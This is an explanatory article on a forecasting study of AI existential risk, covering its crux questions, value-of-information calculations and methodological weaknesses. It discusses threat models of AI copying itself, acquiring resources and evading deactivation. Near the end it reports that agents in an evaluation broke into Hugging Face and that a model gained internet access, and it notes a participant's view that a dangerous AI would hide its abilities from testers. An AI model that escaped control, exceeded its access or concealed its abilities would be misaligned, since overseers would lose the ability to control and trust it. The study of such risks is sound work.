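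The concerned group's argument starts from what can happen to a less intelligent species. When humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents without anyone planning it. Companies are now trying to build something more capable than people without knowing how to control its goals. To survive, humanity has to solve a hard technical problem, apply the solution everywhere and resist strong commercial pressure to hurry, and it may not get a second chance. Past technologies are a poor guide because none of them could outthink its makers. Waiting for direct evidence is also dangerous, because the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

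Teshi, a concerned participant, called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". Choosing one over the other can greatly change a risk estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which was the skeptics' starting median. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a 94% chance. The chance of all five is 0.94⁵, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% risk of extinction, close to the concerned group's 25%.

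The length of either list of steps is weak evidence, since anyone can lengthen a list by splitting a step in two. Forecasters also have to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. For example, the remaining steps might be much easier for an AI that had already escaped human control, and a skeptic who ignored this would underestimate the risk. A concerned forecaster would overestimate it by assuming that every safeguard has to work when any one of several would be enough.

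Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the difference meant. One suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments only because it is predicting a break with the past, which precedent can't support. Another accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and considered the failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters strong evidence against this one. A third asked whether concerned people also trust such arguments on other subjects. The study covered only AI, so it can't answer that. It shows that the camps reason differently about AI, but not that their worldviews differ more broadly.

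In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the dispute without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break down what guests had said on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were over causes and effects, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values. A podcast captures only the reasons people choose to give, but the pattern fits the 2023 study well.

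It also suggests that Tetlock's worry about disputes where each side fears a different kind of error applies less here than it might. Several skeptics described their own low forecasts as alarming. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The participants heard many arguments but received little new evidence about AI, and those who already knew the arguments had little reason to change their views. Their failure to converge therefore does not prove they were stubborn. They could still have treated a thoughtful opponent's disagreement as a reason to doubt themselves, but they mostly did not, because neither camp trusted the other's way of reasoning enough.

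### Weaknesses of the design

Unlike the 2001 protocol, the project included no experiments. Kahneman and Hertwig each had to face a result that went against him, whereas the AI participants could only forecast how they would react to events that might happen by 2030, and people may predict their own reactions badly. Concerned forecasters often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates of the risk, but a few then lowered those estimates substantially because policymakers had started paying attention.

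The participants were anonymous and, contrary to the 2001 rules, were not authors. The institute's researchers wrote the report and invited participants to suggest changes to how it explained their disagreements. Anonymity lets people change their minds without losing face, so fear of embarrassment is probably not why so few did. But it also meant nobody had publicly promised to take an unwelcome result seriously.

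With 11 people in each camp, one or two can shift a median. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without the discussions, so it cannot separate the effect of talking to opponents from the effect of GPT-4. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the camps is weak evidence about opinion in general. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, between the two camps.

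The skeptics had extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, and they put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group. How little their opinions moved is therefore more informative. The study is a weaker test of whether the skeptics' arguments could persuade the concerned group, who had no matching reading list.

The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), was published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It has two new authors, Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, which is less hopeful than "the potential and pitfalls" in the 2024 report's subtitle.

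The study's hardest weakness to fix afterwards is that the two camps came from almost entirely different professions. Nine of the 11 skeptics were professional-standard generalist forecasters, while the concerned group came mostly from one network of people who study AI risk. The difference in their forecasts could come from knowledge of AI, habits learned in forecasting tournaments, or their social circles. A study that also recruited worried superforecasters and more AI researchers who are unworried could begin to separate these explanations.

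## Which events by 2030 would change the forecasters' minds

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the participants looked for cruxes, earlier events that would change their minds. They and the institute's researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent about ten minutes answering each one. After 33 of these questions, they spent about an hour on each of four more, three of which were new versions of earlier ones. All the questions resolve by 2030 except one on economic growth, which runs to 2070.

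For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. The researchers used these answers and each person's overall forecast to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because the overall forecast must equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance that the event happens or doesn't. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, thinks an event has a 35% chance, and would raise the risk to 28% if it happened. Without the event, the risk must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 of 647 sets of answers that were contradictory or implied complete certainty.

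### Measuring a crux

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. The researchers measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, using base-10 logarithms, it is:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

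If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, then:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

In the example above, the rise from 20% to 28% has a divergence of 0.0080, and the fall to 15.7% has one of 0.0027. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045. The researchers used logarithms to give weight to changes in small probabilities, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

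A figure like 0.0045 is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers also report it as a percent of maximum. The maximum is the value of a question that would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, that value is 0.217, so the question in the example scores 2.1% of the maximum.

Value of discrimination (VOD) is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement expected after they learn the answer to a question. The researchers measured the disagreement between forecasts a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a). VOD is positive for a convergent crux and negative for a divergent one, and its percent of maximum is the share of the present disagreement that would disappear. The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so the researchers combined their estimates using the geometric mean of the odds.

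A hypothetical pair of forecasters illustrates a strong crux. Alice is 99% sure that human-level AI is coming and puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Bob gives each a 1% chance, but would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 60% if the AI arrived. Learning whether it arrives would remove about 40% of their disagreement in expectation. No question in the study came close to that for the median pair of opponents.

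### What would move each camp

The table shows some of the events the participants considered. At the start, the median forecast of catastrophe was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the skeptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
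| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
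| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person. That is why the concerned group seems to stay at 25% after the evaluators' finding, although most of its members would change their forecasts.

Each camp's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. For the skeptics, those experts were superforecasters (1.15% of maximum). For the concerned group, they were alignment researchers (2.43%), who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The question about superforecasters was slightly informative for the concerned group, at 0.43%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all. Gus, a skeptic, said that "if they don't convince me now", a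 change in their views might not convince him either.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such changes of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply following their peers. That is sensible, but it makes these questions less useful to outsiders, who still don't know what evidence would persuade those peers.

The camps' other top questions did not overlap. The concerned group focused on war between major powers and progress on alignment. Skeptics, who doubted that anything could kill everyone, focused on whether superforecasters would come to expect a technology that could, and whether AI systems would seek power in the real world.

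Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. These included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. Two of the six were about instrumental convergence, which both camps considered important, so the wording was probably at fault. One asked for four peer-reviewed examples of it, which Ume, a concerned participant, thought would be easy to produce. Wesley, also concerned, said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

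### The best convergent crux

The best crux for bringing opponents together, or "convergent crux", was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, known as ARC Evals during the study, is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Either the quick or the longer version of this question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best crux was the strongest for only seven pairs.

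Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators reach the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected divergence is therefore 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401 = 0.466, which is 5.35% less than now. The study's headline result that one of its best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap comes from this calculation.

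Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the gap in percentage points would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48. They seem to have taken 5.35% off 22.7, but that percentage applies to the divergence, not to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so the expected narrowing is slightly less than they report, about 1 point instead of 1.2.

Yael would not expect even that much convergence. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, which is 22.7 again. It has to stay there because people who expected evidence to lower their forecast on average should already have lowered it, and Blake's forecast barely moves either way. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9, so only Blake expects the two to end up closer together. The convergence therefore comes from averaging in Blake's lower probability, which is reasonable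 for a neutral observer who thinks either of them could be right about AI's abilities.

The gap between the two forecasters narrows only if evaluators do not reach the finding, because Yael then becomes less worried. If evaluators do reach it, both become more worried and the gap widens by more than seven points.

Other pairs would react differently. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% after such a finding, and Kim, another skeptic, from 0.02% to 5%. Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI would either hide these abilities or use them, so one that openly demonstrated them to its testers would probably be safe.

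The concerned group also expects the skeptics to learn more from this question than the skeptics themselves expect to. The skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times higher when the researchers keep the skeptics' reactions but use the concerned group's estimates of how likely the finding is. A skeptic who gives the finding a 1% chance expects to learn almost nothing from the question, but could still change their forecast a lot if the finding came true.

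### Questions that would drive them apart

The strongest divergent crux, the question expected to widen a disagreement most, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. Riley, from the concerned group, put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if this happened or raise it to 33.8% if it did not. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and Claire 1%, which combine to 4.8%, so Riley would most likely become more worried. The expected gap between their forecasts is about 32.9 points, up from 30. The report gives 33.1 because it applies the expected 10.33% increase in divergence, a different measure, to the gap.

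The question about explosive growth was whether, by 2070, world GDP in some year would exceed its previous record by more than 15%. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest forecast from a skeptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from a concerned participant, 15%. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.93% of maximum. But people within each camp also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no connection.

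Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, would respond to explosive growth in opposite ways. Vincent would put the risk at 60% after explosive growth and 13.9% without it, because AI that can transform the economy is probably powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would put it at 1% after explosive growth and 19.8% without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took such growth as proof that people had learned to control very powerful systems. The split comes partly from this wording and partly from a real disagreement. People who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth may wrongly assume that they agree on what it would mean for safety.

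### How far to trust these results

The skeptics' low forecasts limit how much any question could matter to them. The maximum value of information (VOI) for someone at 0.1% is about 0.0034, compared with 0.24 for someone at 25%. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ever raising that forecast to 1%. Expressing VOI as a percentage of its maximum makes the camps easier to compare, but a high percentage can still represent a small expected change.

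The headline figure of 5% is the share of the median pair's disagreement that one question would remove. How much individuals expected to learn is measured separately, by VOI. The median participant's own best question achieved 5.29% of the maximum VOI in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. The cruxes might explain more together than any one does alone, but nobody forecast how they would react to several surprises at once. The figures can't simply be added up, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

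Several answers changed greatly when participants had more time. The concerned group's median risk after two escalating AI disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, so an event that had raised their estimate of the risk now lowered it. One member of that group answered 90% and another 6%. The skeptics first gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the longer version, they gave about a 50% chance that it would adopt at least five. The wording had changed slightly, but they should not have rated a harder target more than three times as likely.

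In the data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, participants' overall forecasts also shifted between questions. Yael's overall forecast started at 22.9% on the METR question and 17.5% on one about robots. With only 11 people in each camp, much of the ranking is noise. When the researchers redrew the samples at random, the skeptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about 75% of the redraws.

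Vague wording makes the answers harder to interpret. James, a skeptic, pointed out that the METR finding could be "Yes, but only barely", with no sign that the AI would harm anyone. A reader of the institute's summary asked what evading deactivation meant. An AI could rent servers from several cloud companies so that its copies replaced one another, or it could break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. A skeptic may have pictured the mildest event that counts and a concerned participant the worst, so their answers could differ even if they would react identically to the same event. Most participants also seem to have forecast what an event would reveal about the world, not what it would cause. For example, new regulation could make AI safer but still be a bad sign if governments acted because AI had become frightening.

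Another critic, who builds forecasting systems, welcomed the attempt to measure cruxes but could not use them to improve a model of the world. Participants had spent an average of about 55 hours on 38 questions, and the critic wanted fewer forecasts and more explicit models, with sources and numbers that others could check and change. This seems fair, since readers have no calculation to show whether Yael's hypothetical move from 22.9% to 30.5% is too large.

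### What had happened by December 2026

The mathematics question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems, and AI has already met that condition. AI would count as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, but he had also been working on the problem with AI, so the dispute does not affect the answer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the formal ruling and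 would struggle to justify a "no".

The skeptics' median forecast on this question was 20%, closer to the outcome than the concerned group's 10%. But the result should change little, since the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not.

Another of the skeptics' top cruxes may be close to a "yes". The question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost them at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. The skeptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI later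 paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The break-in looks like the kind of behaviour the question was meant to cover, but a temporary pause may not count as trying to disable a system.

The METR question still appears to be open. An evaluator has to conclude that AI has all three abilities, so an incident alone can't settle it. The July agents showed that they could coordinate and get into other people's computers, which bears on acquiring resources. Copying themselves and surviving a determined attempt to shut them down are further steps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It is a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which AI agents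 run outside their developers' control. But the period it covers ended in March, four months before the break-in. If evaluators eventually reach that conclusion about all three abilities, people like Gus and Kim should become much more worried, while Blake and Yael would disagree more than they did in 2023.

Early results from the XPT, the 2022 tournament that led to the study, show that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question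 and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The four AI results are weak evidence that experts forecast AI better in general, because rapid progress in language models affected all four.

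The institute found no significant link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Many more XPT questions resolve in 2030, along with most of the cruxes. The results will show who forecast the decade better, but on the evidence so far, they may be of little help in judging whose forecast for 2100 to trust.
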